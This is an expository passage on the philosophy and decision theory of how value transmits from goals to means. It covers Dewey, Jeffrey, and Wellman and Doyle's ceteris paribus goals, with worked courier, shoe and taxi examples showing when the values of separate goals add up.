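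The probability that the means works is still not quite the right measure, because the end might come about anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who is sure to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve the patient's pain. If the doctor also gives Drug 2, it will neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it to form a third drug, which will relieve the pain. Drug 2 would be part of the cause of the relief, but the doctor seems to have no reason to give it. Any drawback, however small, is enough to decide against Drug 2, so apparently nothing counted in favour of giving it.

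A simple formula that handles this case multiplies the strength of the reason for an end E by the difference that the means M makes to its probability:

[P(E | M) − P(E | not M)] × (strength of the reason for E)

For Drug 2 the difference is 1 − 1 = 0. The courier compared routes by the same kind of difference. If the courier would otherwise stay at home, hiring the helicopter raises the chance of delivery from 0 to 1, so the full 100 carries over. If the courier would otherwise take the ring road, hiring the helicopter raises the chance from 0.95 to 1, so only 5 carries over. The amount that carries over therefore depends on what the agent would do instead, as well as on the end and the means.

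### Does a terrible means inherit anything?

An agent can also go wrong by passing a reason from an end to a subgoal, and then to a means of achieving that subgoal. In an example by Ryan Millsap, a baker named Kenny has a reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. He therefore has a reason to bake a loaf, and one way to do that is to bake a giant loaf that uses up all the flour. This would achieve the subgoal but ruin the display, because he would have no flour left for the cake.

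Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020), in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, give a more extreme case. If every reason for an end transmits to the means, a reason to make a friend happy gives someone a reason to buy him a present, then to steal his money to pay for it, and then to kill him to get the money. Philosophers can block this chain by letting only final reasons transmit, meaning reasons to do something that don't depend on its being a means to something else. Killing the friend is not a means to making him happy, so the reason to make him happy gives no reason to kill him.

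But some terrible means lead directly to a good end. Kiesewetter and Gertken imagine the president of a powerful country who could end a mild headache by taking a pill or by launching a nuclear missile that would immediately kill the president and hundreds of thousands of others. In another of their cases, someone has promised a friend a birthday surprise and could keep the promise by cutting off a hand and giving it to him. If a worthwhile end gives a person a reason to take every means to it, the president has a reason to launch the missile and the person who made the promise has a reason to cut off the hand.

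Philosophers who accept this principle have two replies. The first is that the president's reason was only a reason to avoid pain in ways that don't involve needless harm. Kiesewetter and Gertken find this artificial, since every reason anybody has would need the same complicated qualification. The more popular reply, which Mark Schroeder developed and Raz and Kolodny also use, is that the reason exists but other reasons massively outweigh it. People usually mention a reason only if it might affect the decision, so it sounds wrong to say that the president has a reason to launch, even though it is true.

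Kiesewetter and Gertken answer that people often mention reasons that are certain to be outweighed. The reasons to save a thousand valuable paintings far outweigh the reasons to save one other painting, but nobody finds it odd to say that there is a reason to save that one too. They also suggest stating explicitly that "a reason" needn't be strong enough to matter, and then asking about the missile again. To them, the claim still sounds just as wrong. They concede that this doesn't refute the principle, but they count it as a considerable disadvantage.

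The difference in probability explains some of the intuition. If the president would otherwise take the pill, launching the missile makes relief no more likely, so it inherits no value from that end, just like Drug 2. But it seems almost as strange to say that a president who has run out of pills has a reason to launch, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

Everybody in this debate agrees that the president should not launch, but they disagree about why. If relieving the headache is a reason to launch that is outweighed, relief counts in favour of both the pill and the missile at its usual value, and the deaths count separately against the missile. An agent could then fix the value of the goal in advance and subtract everything else. If there is no such reason, relief counts for something when it comes from a pill and for nothing when it comes from a missile, and a single fixed value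 for the goal can't represent that.

### Dewey and the roast pig

All these principles start from the worth of the end and determine how much of it carries over to the means. The American philosopher John Dewey thought starting there was a mistake. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that people can't properly appraise an end apart from the means to it, and he illustrated this with a story by the English essayist Charles Lamb.

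In Lamb's *A Dissertation upon Roast Pig*, a comic essay from the early nineteenth century, a boy in ancient China called Bo-bo accidentally burns down the family cottage with a litter of pigs inside. He touches one of the pigs, burns his fingers, puts them in his mouth and discovers roast pork. He and his father Ho-ti then repeatedly burn down their cottage to roast more pigs. When the neighbours find out, they burn down their houses too, until somebody realises that a pig can be cooked without burning down a house.

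Dewey comments that the villagers' method would not be absurd if ends had their value independently of the means, since the villagers wanted roast pork and got it. The method is absurd only because it destroys houses when there are other ways to roast a pig.

The story works well against goal-level valuation, which scores burning down a house and using a spit equally. It is a weaker argument that the pork's own value depends on how the villagers cook it. Suppose the pork is worth 10, a house 500 and the wood for a small fire 1. Burning down the house is then worth 10 − 500 = −490, and using a spit is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Someone who valued the pork at 10 before thinking about how to cook it could still see that the villagers were being foolish, as long as they subtracted the value of what was burned.

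The pig example supports only the more modest of Dewey's two claims, that people ought to judge the whole course of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates this claim with a walker on the way to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log she finds that is long enough to cross it is narrow at the end, and she has bad balance, so she may decide that the lake isn't so attractive after all. There may also be a hungry-looking bear on the far side, so crossing successfully could put her in danger. Getting to the lake was only a provisional aim, and Dewey thought it irrational to treat it as fixed before considering the difficulty of getting there and the consequences of arriving. A classical planner does treat its goal as fixed, so it never evaluates whether to abandon it.

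Dewey also thought that deliberation can change how much people care about things. For example, a man who usually buys cheap, durable suits may put style above price when he needs a suit to interview for a much better-paid job. Fixed preferences can partly explain this, because he may have wanted a better job all along and a stylish suit may help him get it. But Dewey held that thinking it over may also lead the man to prize style more for itself. An agent that permanently fixed how much weight it gave each thing it cared about would not change in this way.

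The stronger claim is that ends have no value apart from means. Dewey rejected the idea that a thing can have intrinsic value, meaning value in itself regardless of context. The usual objection is that means must be means to something. If every value depended on some further consequence, the chain would never end, and there would be nothing to weigh against the cost of a house. People also seem to value many things for their own sake. Raz's examples are a beautiful piece of music, canoeing down the Colorado River, and understanding Kant's philosophy in all its details.

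Dewey accepted some of this. He distinguished prizing something, which can be as immediate as a child's delight in an ice cream, from appraising it in light of what it requires and leads to. He agreed that deliberation eventually comes up against "the brute act of holding something dear", but added that people can later question any particular attachment, perhaps because of what happened when they acted on it. In *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive*, Eames describes the difficulty of maintaining both parts of this view. Dewey's theory risks becoming a form of subjectivism if all valuing is immediate, or a form of idealism if valuing depends on inquiry at every level.

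Taken literally, the stronger claim is hard to defend, since people who didn't already prize something would have no basis for appraising costs and consequences. But this objection concerns only where value comes from. How much something valued for itself is worth may still depend on the setting. Someone can love canoeing for its own sake and still find a trip spoiled because they lied to a dying parent to get the time off. G. E. Moore, who firmly believed in intrinsic value, also held that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. The canoeist might count the lie as a separate wrong to subtract from a trip that was as good as ever, or might say that the lie made the trip itself worth less. The canoeist can fix the trip's value before knowing how they will get the time off only under the first description.

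## Does a goal have a value that does not depend on how it is reached?

Judging what a canoe trip or a parcel's arrival is worth means comparing having it with not having it. Each can happen in many ways, and the answer can depend on which of them the agent compares. Wellman and Doyle looked for a comparison that would base goals on preferences over whole outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had earlier proposed averaging over the ways a condition might come true. In general, neither approach gives a goal a single value that an agent can fix before considering its plans.

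### Why successes don't always beat failures

On the simplest reading, someone who has a goal considers every outcome that satisfies it at least as good as every outcome that doesn't. The earlier example of the hungry monkey and the bananas is one counterexample. Wellman and Doyle grant that this reading is closer to the truth in chess, where a player mostly cares about winning. Even there, a draw is better than a loss, and some games in a match or tournament matter more than others.

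The courier is another counterexample. With all costs included, the courier's six outcomes have these utilities:

| Plan | Utility if the parcel arrives | Utility if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Take the ring road | 80 | −20 |
| Take a shortcut across a planted field | 30 | −70 |
| Hire a helicopter | −20 | (cannot happen) |
| Do nothing | (cannot happen) | 0 |

A delivery by helicopter is worse than staying at home, and no better than a failed trip on the ring road.

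The simple reading does even worse when an agent has several goals, as *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) proves. Suppose the courier wants the parcel to arrive and the crops to survive. Delivering across the field achieves only the first goal, and staying at home achieves only the second. If every outcome in which the parcel arrives is at least as good as every outcome in which it doesn't, delivering across the field is at least as good as staying at home. If every outcome in which the crops survive is at least as good as every outcome in which they don't, staying at home is at least as good as delivering. The courier must therefore value the two equally, whatever is in the parcel and however large the field is.

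Their theorem extends this to any number of independent goals. The agent can distinguish only three grades of outcome: those that satisfy all its goals, those that satisfy some, and those that satisfy none. An agent with ten goals would be indifferent between achieving nine of them and achieving one. *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) gives a more familiar case. Someone who likes high pay and short hours would have to be indifferent between a well-paid job with long hours and a badly paid job with short ones.

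### Comparing outcomes with everything else equal

Wellman and Doyle's solution is to compare a success only with a failure that matches it in every other respect. To say what "every other respect" covers, they use a framing, which is a way of describing each outcome by a list of attributes so that different outcomes always get different lists. Formally, a framing is a one-to-one map

φ : Ω → A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

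where Ω is the set of outcomes and each Aᵢ is the set of values that attribute i can take. One attribute records whether the condition G holds. The rest are the residual attributes, which we can bundle together as r. Each outcome is then a pair, either (G, r) or (¬G, r), where ¬G means that G doesn't hold.

G is a goal in this framing if

(G, r) ≽ (¬G, r) for every r for which both outcomes are possible

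where ≽ means "is at least as good as". G is a strict goal if it also makes the outcome strictly better for at least one r. The residual attributes can therefore make a goal irrelevant in some circumstances, but they can never make it better to lack it.

Suppose the courier describes outcomes by whether the parcel arrives and which plan the courier used. Arriving is better than not arriving both with the ring road (80 against −20) and with the field (30 against −70), so arrival is a strict goal. The definition does not involve comparing a delivery by helicopter with staying at home, because those outcomes differ in the plan as well as in whether the parcel arrives.

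Wellman and Doyle treat a goal as a direction along one dimension of the outcome. Their definition specifies which direction is better, but not by how much. Arriving could improve the outcome by 100 on one route and by 5 on another, and it would still be a goal.

### What goals leave undecided

A set of goals in this sense also ranks some outcomes. One outcome is at least as good as another, as far as the goals go, if both have the same residual attributes and the first satisfies every goal that the second does. If the courier has a letter to deliver as well as the parcel, on any given route delivering both is at least as good as delivering either one, and delivering either one is at least as good as delivering neither. The goals don't determine whether the courier should prefer to deliver only the parcel or only the letter, or how outcomes on different routes compare.

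Wellman and Doyle prove that no further comparisons follow if the framing is exact, meaning that every combination of attribute values describes a possible outcome. For any other pair of outcomes, two agents with the same goals could rank the pair in opposite orders.

When the effects of actions are certain, an agent can use its goals alone to prefer one plan to another only if the first achieves every goal the second achieves and has exactly the same residual attributes. Two routes rarely use the same amounts of time and fuel, so an agent that cares about either can hardly ever rank them by its goals alone. It also needs to know how strongly it prefers each goal and how its goals interact.

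Goal-level valuation fills part of this gap by giving every goal a constant utility. Wellman and Doyle accept that this is consistent with their definition, but they think it imposes far more regularity on an agent's preferences than people ordinarily imply when they say they have a goal.

Achieving a goal also need not raise expected utility. The goal is better than its opposite if nothing else changes, but other things often change when an agent achieves it. Suppose the courier's manager often gives an extra night shift to couriers who have just delivered something, so the chance of a night shift is 0.6 if the parcel arrives and 0.1 if it doesn't. Arrival adds 100 to the courier's utility whether or not there is a night shift, and a night shift subtracts 250 because of lost sleep. Since arrival raises the chance of a night shift by 0.5, it adds an expected loss of 0.5 × 250 = 125, which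 leaves the courier 25 worse off on balance. Arrival is still a goal by Wellman and Doyle's definition, because the definition compares only outcomes that match on whether there is a night shift.

### Is wearing a raincoat a goal?

Whether something counts as a goal can also depend on how the agent describes outcomes. In Wellman and Doyle's example, the agent describes them by whether it is wearing a raincoat, whether it is out in the rain, and whether its dog is free of fleas. The agent prefers not to be out in the rain and prefers its dog to have no fleas. It prefers to wear the raincoat if it is out in the rain and not to wear it otherwise. The following utilities fit these preferences, with 1 added to each if the dog has no fleas.

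| | Out in the rain | Not out in the rain |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing a raincoat | 5 | 8 |
| Not wearing a raincoat | 0 | 10 |

If the framing has one attribute for each condition, the results are what we would expect. Staying out of the rain is a goal, because it is better both with the coat (8 against 5) and without it (10 against 0). A dog without fleas is also a goal. Neither wearing the raincoat nor going without it is a goal, because the coat makes the agent better off in the rain (5 against 0) but worse off out of it (8 against 10).

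But the agent could describe the same outcomes with a different list of attributes:

- whether it is wearing the raincoat
- whether the dog is free of fleas
- whether it is wearing the raincoat and not out in the rain
- whether it is without the raincoat and not out in the rain

This list still distinguishes every outcome from every other. To test whether wearing the raincoat is a goal, we have to change that attribute and keep the other three the same. If the agent isn't out in the rain, this is impossible, because taking off the coat also changes the last two attributes. If the agent is out in the rain, the last two attributes are false with or without the coat, so we can make the comparison, and wearing the coat has the higher value, 5 against 0. Wearing the raincoat is now a goal. If the last two attributes were about being out in the rain instead, we could make the comparison only when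 the agent isn't out in the rain, and going without the coat would be a goal.

Wellman and Doyle prove that anything that is a goal in an exact framing is a goal in every framing, so staying out of the rain remains a goal under any redescription. They also prove that if neither a condition nor its opposite is a strict goal in some framing, then one framing makes the condition a strict goal and another makes its opposite a strict goal, unless the agent is always indifferent to the condition. Neither of these two framings needs to contain a redundant attribute, meaning one whose value the other attributes always determine.

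This result does not depend on strange attributes such as "coatless and out of the rain", which nobody would naturally use to describe a day. Doyle and colleagues also get it by changing what the agent knows. If the agent knows that it will be out in the rain, it can ignore every outcome in which it isn't, and wearing the raincoat becomes a goal. A programmer who listed an agent's goals during a wet month might reasonably include "wear a raincoat", and the agent would then wear one on sunny days too.

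Wellman and Doyle suggest replacing the raincoat goal with a condition that the agent wants in all circumstances. This could be a qualified condition, such as not being out in the rain without a coat, or a more fundamental one, such as being dry. Both suggestions support their main point, because the programmer has to know how the agent feels about the coat in each kind of weather before finding the better goal.

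### Why part of a goal may not be a goal

Planning programs often break a compound goal such as "p and q" into the subgoals p and q and work on each separately. Wellman and Doyle show that the parts may not be goals at all, even if the agent wants the whole.

Doyle and colleagues give an abstract example with four outcomes. The best is both p and q, followed by neither, then only p, and the worst is only q. A tenant who wants to move might have preferences like these. Let p be signing a lease on a new flat and q be giving notice on the old one. Doing both is worth 50, and doing neither is worth 0. Signing the lease without giving notice is worth −30, because the tenant must pay two rents. Giving notice without signing the lease is worth −80, because the tenant has nowhere to live.

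Moving house is a goal for this tenant, but signing the lease isn't, because it lowers the tenant's utility by 30 if they haven't given notice and raises it by 130 if they have. Similarly, giving notice is worth 80 to a tenant with a new lease and −80 to one without. A planner that treated both steps as goals would count either one as progress, even if the other later turned out to be impossible. It would also have no basis for ordering them. The order matters if the tenant can give notice at any time but has only an even chance of getting the new flat. Giving notice first then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 80 = −15, while waiting for the lease has an expected utility of 0.5 × 50 = 25.

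The same failure can occur with "or". A traveller who wants a train ticket or a plane ticket may not want one if they already have the other. In both cases, we can infer little about someone's preferences over the parts from their preferences over the combination.

Doyle and Wellman still see breaking up goals as a sensible way for planners to start. They compare it to searching a country for the person who best combines height and intelligence. That person needn't be the tallest or the smartest, but it is still sensible to start looking among the tall and the smart. They ask designers to recognise the risk that the program will act against the preferences it is supposed to serve.

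### Jeffrey's average

Holding everything else equal gives a goal a direction but not a size. Jeffrey's approach gives a size to any condition at all. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), he treated preferences as preferences between items of news. Each possible item of news has a desirability, which is the expected utility of the world given that the news is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes it as

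Des(G) = Σᵢ P(Gᵢ | G) × Des(Gᵢ)

where G₁, G₂ and so on are the different ways in which G could be true. An agent can use the formula for its own acts and for things it can't control. As Jeffrey points out in a later chapter, *Decision*, people can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one even though they know they can't affect the weather.

To show that it matters how a goal is reached, Jeffrey gives the example of a person who would rather gain $1,000 by working than by stealing, even if the chances of success are the same. Some versions of decision theory assume that the gain has the same utility either way. The person can satisfy that assumption by splitting the gain into two outcomes, "$1,000 by work" and "$1,000 by theft". But then the utility of "gaining $1,000" is only an average of the utilities of those two outcomes, weighted by how likely the person is to have gained the money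 each way.

The courier can use the same formula. Leave the helicopter aside, so that a successful delivery is worth 80 by the ring road and 30 across the field. Suppose there are roadworks on the ring road, and the courier thinks that if the parcel arrives, there is a 0.8 chance that it came across the field. The desirability of arrival is then

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40

When the roadworks finish, the courier thinks there is a 0.9 chance that an arrival would be by the ring road, and the desirability of arrival becomes

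0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75

The courier cares as much as before about the parcel, the crops and the driving costs, and only their beliefs about the likely route have changed. If the courier recorded the value of arrival as 40 during the roadworks and never updated it, they would later turn down the delivery for another job worth 50, although the plan to take the ring road has an expected utility of 75.

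An advantage of the average over Wellman and Doyle's definition is that it doesn't depend on the framing. The courier gets the same answer from dividing arrivals by route, weather or time of day, as long as the probabilities and utilities are consistent. The average also always lies between the values of the best and worst ways the goal could come true. But it depends on the courier's beliefs about how likely each way is.

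Some of those beliefs are about what the agent will do. Once the courier has decided to take the ring road, any arrival will be by that road, so the desirability of arrival is 80. If the courier decides to cross the field, it is 30. The courier can't work out the desirability of arrival without a view about which plan they will choose, so they can't use that desirability as a fixed starting point for choosing the plan.

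Jeffrey's comparison also follows different rules from Wellman and Doyle's. Doyle and Wellman show that if one condition is better than another with everything else equal, lacking the second is better than lacking the first. This doesn't follow for Jeffrey's desirabilities. His example is a person who prefers death to dishonour and means to commit suicide if dishonoured. With his numbers, death has a desirability of 0.5 and dishonour −2.9, but being alive tomorrow has 6.8 and not being dishonoured today only 5.5. Being alive is such good news because it means the person very likely hasn't been dishonoured. Its desirability depends on what else it indicates, which in turn depends on how the person planned to respond to dishonour.

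### Holding the means fixed

An obvious reply is that the shift from 40 to 75 comes from counting the crops and the fuel along with the parcel, and not from any change in the value of arrival. To find that value, the courier should hold the route fixed and compare arriving with not arriving. The difference is 80 − (−20) = 100 on the ring road and 30 − (−70) = 100 across the field. Both match the original value of 100, which is the same during the roadworks and after them.

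This reply is right about the courier. It separates the goal from the costs of reaching it, so the courier can keep one figure for arrival and subtract the costs of each route. But it works because the courier's utilities happen to have a particular form. Wellman and Doyle (1992), in *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, give a more general one. If an agent's preferences about one attribute don't depend on the fixed values of the others, its utility function can be written as a multiple of a separate utility for that attribute, plus a remainder, where both the multiple and the remainder can depend on the other attributes. When the attribute is a goal that either holds or doesn't, we can score it as 1 or 0, which gives

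u(G, r) = g(r) + h(r) and u(¬G, r) = h(r)

Here h(r) is the utility of everything else without the goal, and g(r) is the difference that the goal makes when everything else is r. For G to be a goal, g(r) must never be negative. Its value is independent of how the agent reaches it only if g(r) is also the same for every r, which is a much stronger requirement.

The courier's g is 100 for both routes. The raincoat's is 5 in the rain and −2 when it is dry, so wearing the coat isn't a goal. In many other cases, the difference is always positive but varies in size. Suppose the field belongs to the recipient, whom the courier mainly wants to please. Delivery by the ring road still makes a difference of 100, but delivery across the recipient's flattened crops makes a difference of only 40. The shortcut's expected utility falls to 0.99 × 40 − 70 = −30.4, so if the ring road is closed, this courier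 should stay at home. A courier who calculated the difference for the ring road alone and used that 100 for every route would still value the shortcut at 29, and would set off across the field.

So the agent has to say what it is holding fixed, including everything that changes the value of the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same requirement in Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, which assumes that an outcome is equally desirable whatever the state of the world. "I drink lemonade this weekend" doesn't meet this requirement, because lemonade is better on hot days. The outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather", and it may also need to include whether the person is sharing it with a friend who prefers cocoa.

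Adding detail to outcomes causes a problem because Savage's theory also needs the agent to have preferences about acts that pair any outcome with any state of the world. These include an act that leads to drinking lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. Wellman and Doyle avoid impossible combinations by comparing only outcomes that could occur, but the more they hold fixed, the fewer comparisons remain. For instance, if the courier holds fixed whether the recipient has the parcel in their hands, there may be no two possible outcomes that differ only in whether the parcel has arrived. With no outcomes to compare, both arrival and non-arrival automatically count as goals.

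### Bringing the goal about

Another reply is that Jeffrey's formula gives the value of learning that the goal is true, whereas an agent wants to know the value of making it true. These can be very different. In 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the hypothesis that a gene makes some people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Smoking does cause cancer, but if the gene had explained the whole link, learning that someone smoked would have been bad news about their risk of cancer even though smoking did not raise that risk.

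Jeffrey works through the example of a smoker who believes Fisher's hypothesis and thinks they have a 0.3 chance of carrying the bad version of the gene. People with the bad version have a 0.9 chance of continuing to smoke and a 0.2 chance of cancer. For people with the good version, the chances are 0.5 and 0.01. Someone who continues to smoke is therefore more likely to have the bad version, so the probability of cancer is 0.093 given that the smoker continues and 0.025 given that they quit. By Jeffrey's formula, the value of quitting is 1.8 higher than the value of continuing. But if the smoker knew which version they had, continuing would have the higher value, because quitting couldn't change the gene and they enjoy smoking. The difference would be 4.2 with the bad version and 4.96 with the good version.

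The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed calculating an act's desirability under each causal hypothesis, then averaging the results, weighted by the agent's current probabilities for the hypotheses. This puts continuing to smoke ahead by 0.3 × 4.2 + 0.7 × 4.96, or about 4.7, which is the right advice for someone who believes Fisher. Jeffrey prefers this to other causal versions of decision theory, though he doubts that cases like the smoker's are genuine decisions. He thinks such smokers are finding out what their genes have already inclined them to do.

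The correction is useful for goals too. Suppose parcels arrive more often on sunny days, and the courier likes sunshine. If we value a parcel's arrival as a piece of news, its value includes some of the value of sunshine, because arrival is evidence of a sunny day, even though delivering a parcel doesn't affect the weather. Evaluating arrival as something the courier brings about removes that extra value.

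But the courier can't make the parcel arrive without choosing a way to do it. They can turn into the field, join the ring road or phone the helicopter company, and success is worth 30, 80 or −20 respectively. Skyrms's method evaluates acts, and each of these acts has a definite value. To apply the method to the goal, the courier would have to say which act would achieve it, and would then be evaluating a plan.

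The alternative is to imagine an intervention that changes the parcel from undelivered to delivered and changes nothing else. If the courier is at home, the parcel simply appears on the recipient's doorstep. The courier's original figure of 100 is the value of this change, but none of the courier's plans can produce it. The intervention also needs a starting point, because in the version where the recipient owns the field, the same change is worth 100 to a courier on the ring road and 40 to one who has just driven over the crops.

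Doyle and Wellman make this need for a starting point part of their later theory. The philosopher G. H. von Wright had based a logic of preference on comparisons with everything else equal in the 1960s, but they argue that he didn't address how to define "everything else". In their version, the user of the theory has to supply a rule for when two outcomes count as the same apart from the condition in question, and the rule can vary with the context. Craig Boutilier suggested comparing outcomes with everything else normal instead. This is closer to how people usually think about goals, because they have a typical way of achieving them in mind. For the courier, the typical way is the ring road, and a value based on it will be reliable on most days. When the ring road is closed and the recipient owns the field, the courier has to work out the value of a delivery again.

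## When do the values of separate goals add up?

A courier who always delivers by the ring road can rely on a single value for a parcel's arrival. But goal-level valuation and net-benefit valuation also add the values of different goals, and the total can be wrong even if each value is right for its goal alone. Whether adding works depends on how the agent ranks combinations of goals and, if its plans are uncertain, on how it ranks gambles over those combinations.

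### Adding without risk

Suppose the agent knows exactly what each plan will achieve, so it only has to rank outcomes. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if the agent's ranking of outcomes that differ only in that group stays the same whatever the others are. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that this condition can justify a sum. If at least three attributes matter, every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest, and preferences are continuous, then each attribute has its own value function vᵢ, and the total

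v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

ranks all outcomes correctly.

Ten attributes form over a thousand groups, so checking every group for independence would be tedious. W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that checking a few can be enough. Suppose time and money together are independent of everything else, and so are money and comfort together. Then time, money and comfort are each independent of everything else, and so are time and comfort together and all three together.

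Debreu's continuity condition suits money and time but not goals that are either achieved or not. Adding up the values of such goals still requires preferential independence, but independence may not be enough. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a ranking of the combinations of five yes-or-no items that satisfies independence but that no sum can reproduce.

Costs are attributes too, and independence often fails when they are included. Suppose somebody values a left shoe alone at 5, a right shoe alone at 5, and the pair at 100. If shoes are free, a sum ranks the combinations correctly, because counting 1 for each shoe puts the pair first, a single shoe second and no shoes last. But suppose a left shoe costs 50. Buying it is worthwhile for somebody who already has the right shoe, because it adds 95, but not for somebody who has neither, because it adds only 5. The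 trade-off between the left shoe and money depends on the right shoe, so no sum of separate values for the two shoes and the money can rank the outcomes correctly, even when there is no risk.

### Adding under risk

A sum of the goals' values can rank every certain outcome correctly and still rank gambles wrongly, because the ranking of gambles also depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities. Suppose a builder is bidding for two contracts that would each earn 100, and cares only about total earnings. Adding the earnings ranks every certain outcome correctly, but it gives the same expected value, 100, to one contract for certain and to an even chance of both or neither. If the builder is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of total earnings, the certain contract has an expected utility of 10 and the gamble about 7.1.

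Adding the values of separate goals under risk requires the stronger condition of additive independence, which Peter Fishburn studied and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) defines attributes as additively independent if the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities for the values of each attribute taken by itself. The agent then doesn't care how the attributes are correlated. This condition holds exactly when the utility function is a sum of separate functions, one for each attribute.

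For two goals A and B, the test needs only two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of achieving both goals or neither. The second gives an even chance of achieving exactly A or exactly B. Each goal has a probability of one half in both lotteries, so an agent that can add their values must be indifferent. If achieving neither is worth 0, indifference means that

½ u(A and B) = ½ u(A only) + ½ u(B only)

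and doubling both sides gives the sum.

The shoes fail this test, and so do two taxis booked to the same airport. One taxi is worth 50, but the second adds nothing if the first turns up.

| | One alone | Both | Even chance of both or neither | Even chance of exactly one or exactly the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right shoe | 5 | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Two taxis to the airport | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 |

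The shoes are complements: they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and the owner prefers to get both or neither. The taxis are substitutes: they are worth less together than the sum, and the traveller prefers to have exactly one. We can't solve the problem by changing the values of the individual items. If each shoe counts for 50, the pair is correctly valued at 100, but the owner would then pay 20 for a single shoe worth only 5.

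In Bacchus and Grove's example, an agent assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy, and 0 to being neither. Counting 2 for health and 1 for wealth gives totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which are in the right order. But a gamble with an even chance of both or neither has an expected utility of 2.5, while the certainty of health alone has a utility of 2. Adding the separate values gives 1.5 for the gamble and 2 for health alone, so an agent that relied on the sum would wrongly choose health alone.

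### Two shoes in one van

Goal-level valuation uses only each goal's own probability of success, so it gives the same value to two plans that differ only in how likely the goals are to succeed together. Suppose a shop is sending a pair of shoes, worth 100 if both arrive and 5 if only one does. It can send them in one van or split them between two, and each van has a 0.9 chance of arriving, independently of the other. With one van, the shoes arrive together or not at all, so the plan is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. With two vans, the chance that both arrive is 0.81 and the chance that exactly one arrives is 0.18, so the plan is worth 0.81 × 100 + 0.18 × 5 = 81.9, even though each shoe still has a 0.9 chance of arriving.

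If the traveller books two taxis, they should come from different firms. If each taxi has a 0.6 chance of turning up, and both come from a firm whose drivers may all be on strike, booking two is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30, the same as booking one. If the taxis come from different firms and fail independently, the chance that at least one arrives is 0.84, and the bookings are worth 42. Goal-level valuation adds 30 for each taxi and gives 60 in both cases. If each booking costs 15, an agent using this method would expect 60 − 30 = 30 from two bookings and 30 − 15 = 15 from one. Two bookings with different firms are actually worth 42 − 30 = 12 after fees, so the traveller should book only one. At a fee of 10, the second booking is worthwhile because it adds 12. A substitute that would add nothing if the first option were certain to succeed can therefore be worth having as a backup.

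### Moore's organic unities

We found the value of 5 by imagining one shoe without the other. G. E. Moore recommended a similar method for a different purpose in *Principia Ethica* (1903). To find a thing's intrinsic value, he thought, we should consider whether it would be good if it existed entirely alone. But he also thought that values found this way need not add up, a principle that Zimmerman (2015) examines in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*.

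Moore's main example is consciousness of a beautiful object. He held that the object has little or no value if nobody is conscious of it, and that mere consciousness has little value, but that consciousness of a beautiful object is very good. He called such wholes organic unities. A shoe is useful rather than good in itself, so it isn't an organic unity in his sense, but its value has the same structure.

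Moore accounted for the difference by giving the combination a value of its own, which is added to the values of the parts. The pair of shoes is then worth 5 + 5 + 90. On this view, each part keeps its intrinsic value wherever it appears. In *Are There Organic Unities?* (2003), Jonathan Dancy holds instead that even intrinsic value can vary with the context, so a left shoe could be worth 5 alone and 50 as one of a pair. He prefers this account because he thinks that values are essentially linked to reasons. For example, somebody who has the right shoe has a much stronger reason to look for the left one than somebody who has neither.

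The pair is worth 100 on both accounts, so they lead to the same choice of plan. On Moore's account, an agent that values each goal in isolation gets those values right but still lacks the value of the combination. On Dancy's, those values may be wrong once the agent combines the goals. Zimmerman doubts Moore's principle altogether, although many philosophers consider it fundamental to ethics.

### Kagan's additive fallacy

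Shelly Kagan's *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) criticises a common way of arguing in moral philosophy, which is to compare two cases that differ in only one factor. The best-known example comes from James Rachels. One man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, while another sets out to do the same but finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in itself, and he applied this to euthanasia.

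Kagan objected that this inference assumes that each factor contributes a fixed amount, which we can add to what the others contribute. If factors combine in some other way, a factor can make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another. For example, if one factor multiplies another, it has no effect where the other is zero. A traveller would make the same mistake by concluding that taxis are worth nothing because a second taxi adds nothing to a plan that already has one.

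Someone who thinks that values add up can reply that we chose the wrong parts. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of liking to ride his bike and liking to listen to music, but not liking to do both at once. He says there is a reason for this. If the reason were that music drowns out the traffic, we could say that he values riding when he can hear what is around him, so riding with headphones on would lack something he values.

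Schwarz also discusses a view often attributed to Kant, that happiness is valuable in a virtuous person but not in a vicious one. The following numbers fit a strong version of this view, on which happiness in a vicious person makes things worse.

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 in the first row and subtracts 2 in the second, so virtue and happiness have no separate values that add up to these figures. The figures do add up if the parts are instead virtue, worth 4, and getting what one deserves, worth 2. A virtuous person who is happy has both, for a total of 6. A virtuous person who is unhappy has only virtue, for 4. A vicious person who is unhappy has only what they deserve, for 2, and a vicious person who is happy has neither, for 0.

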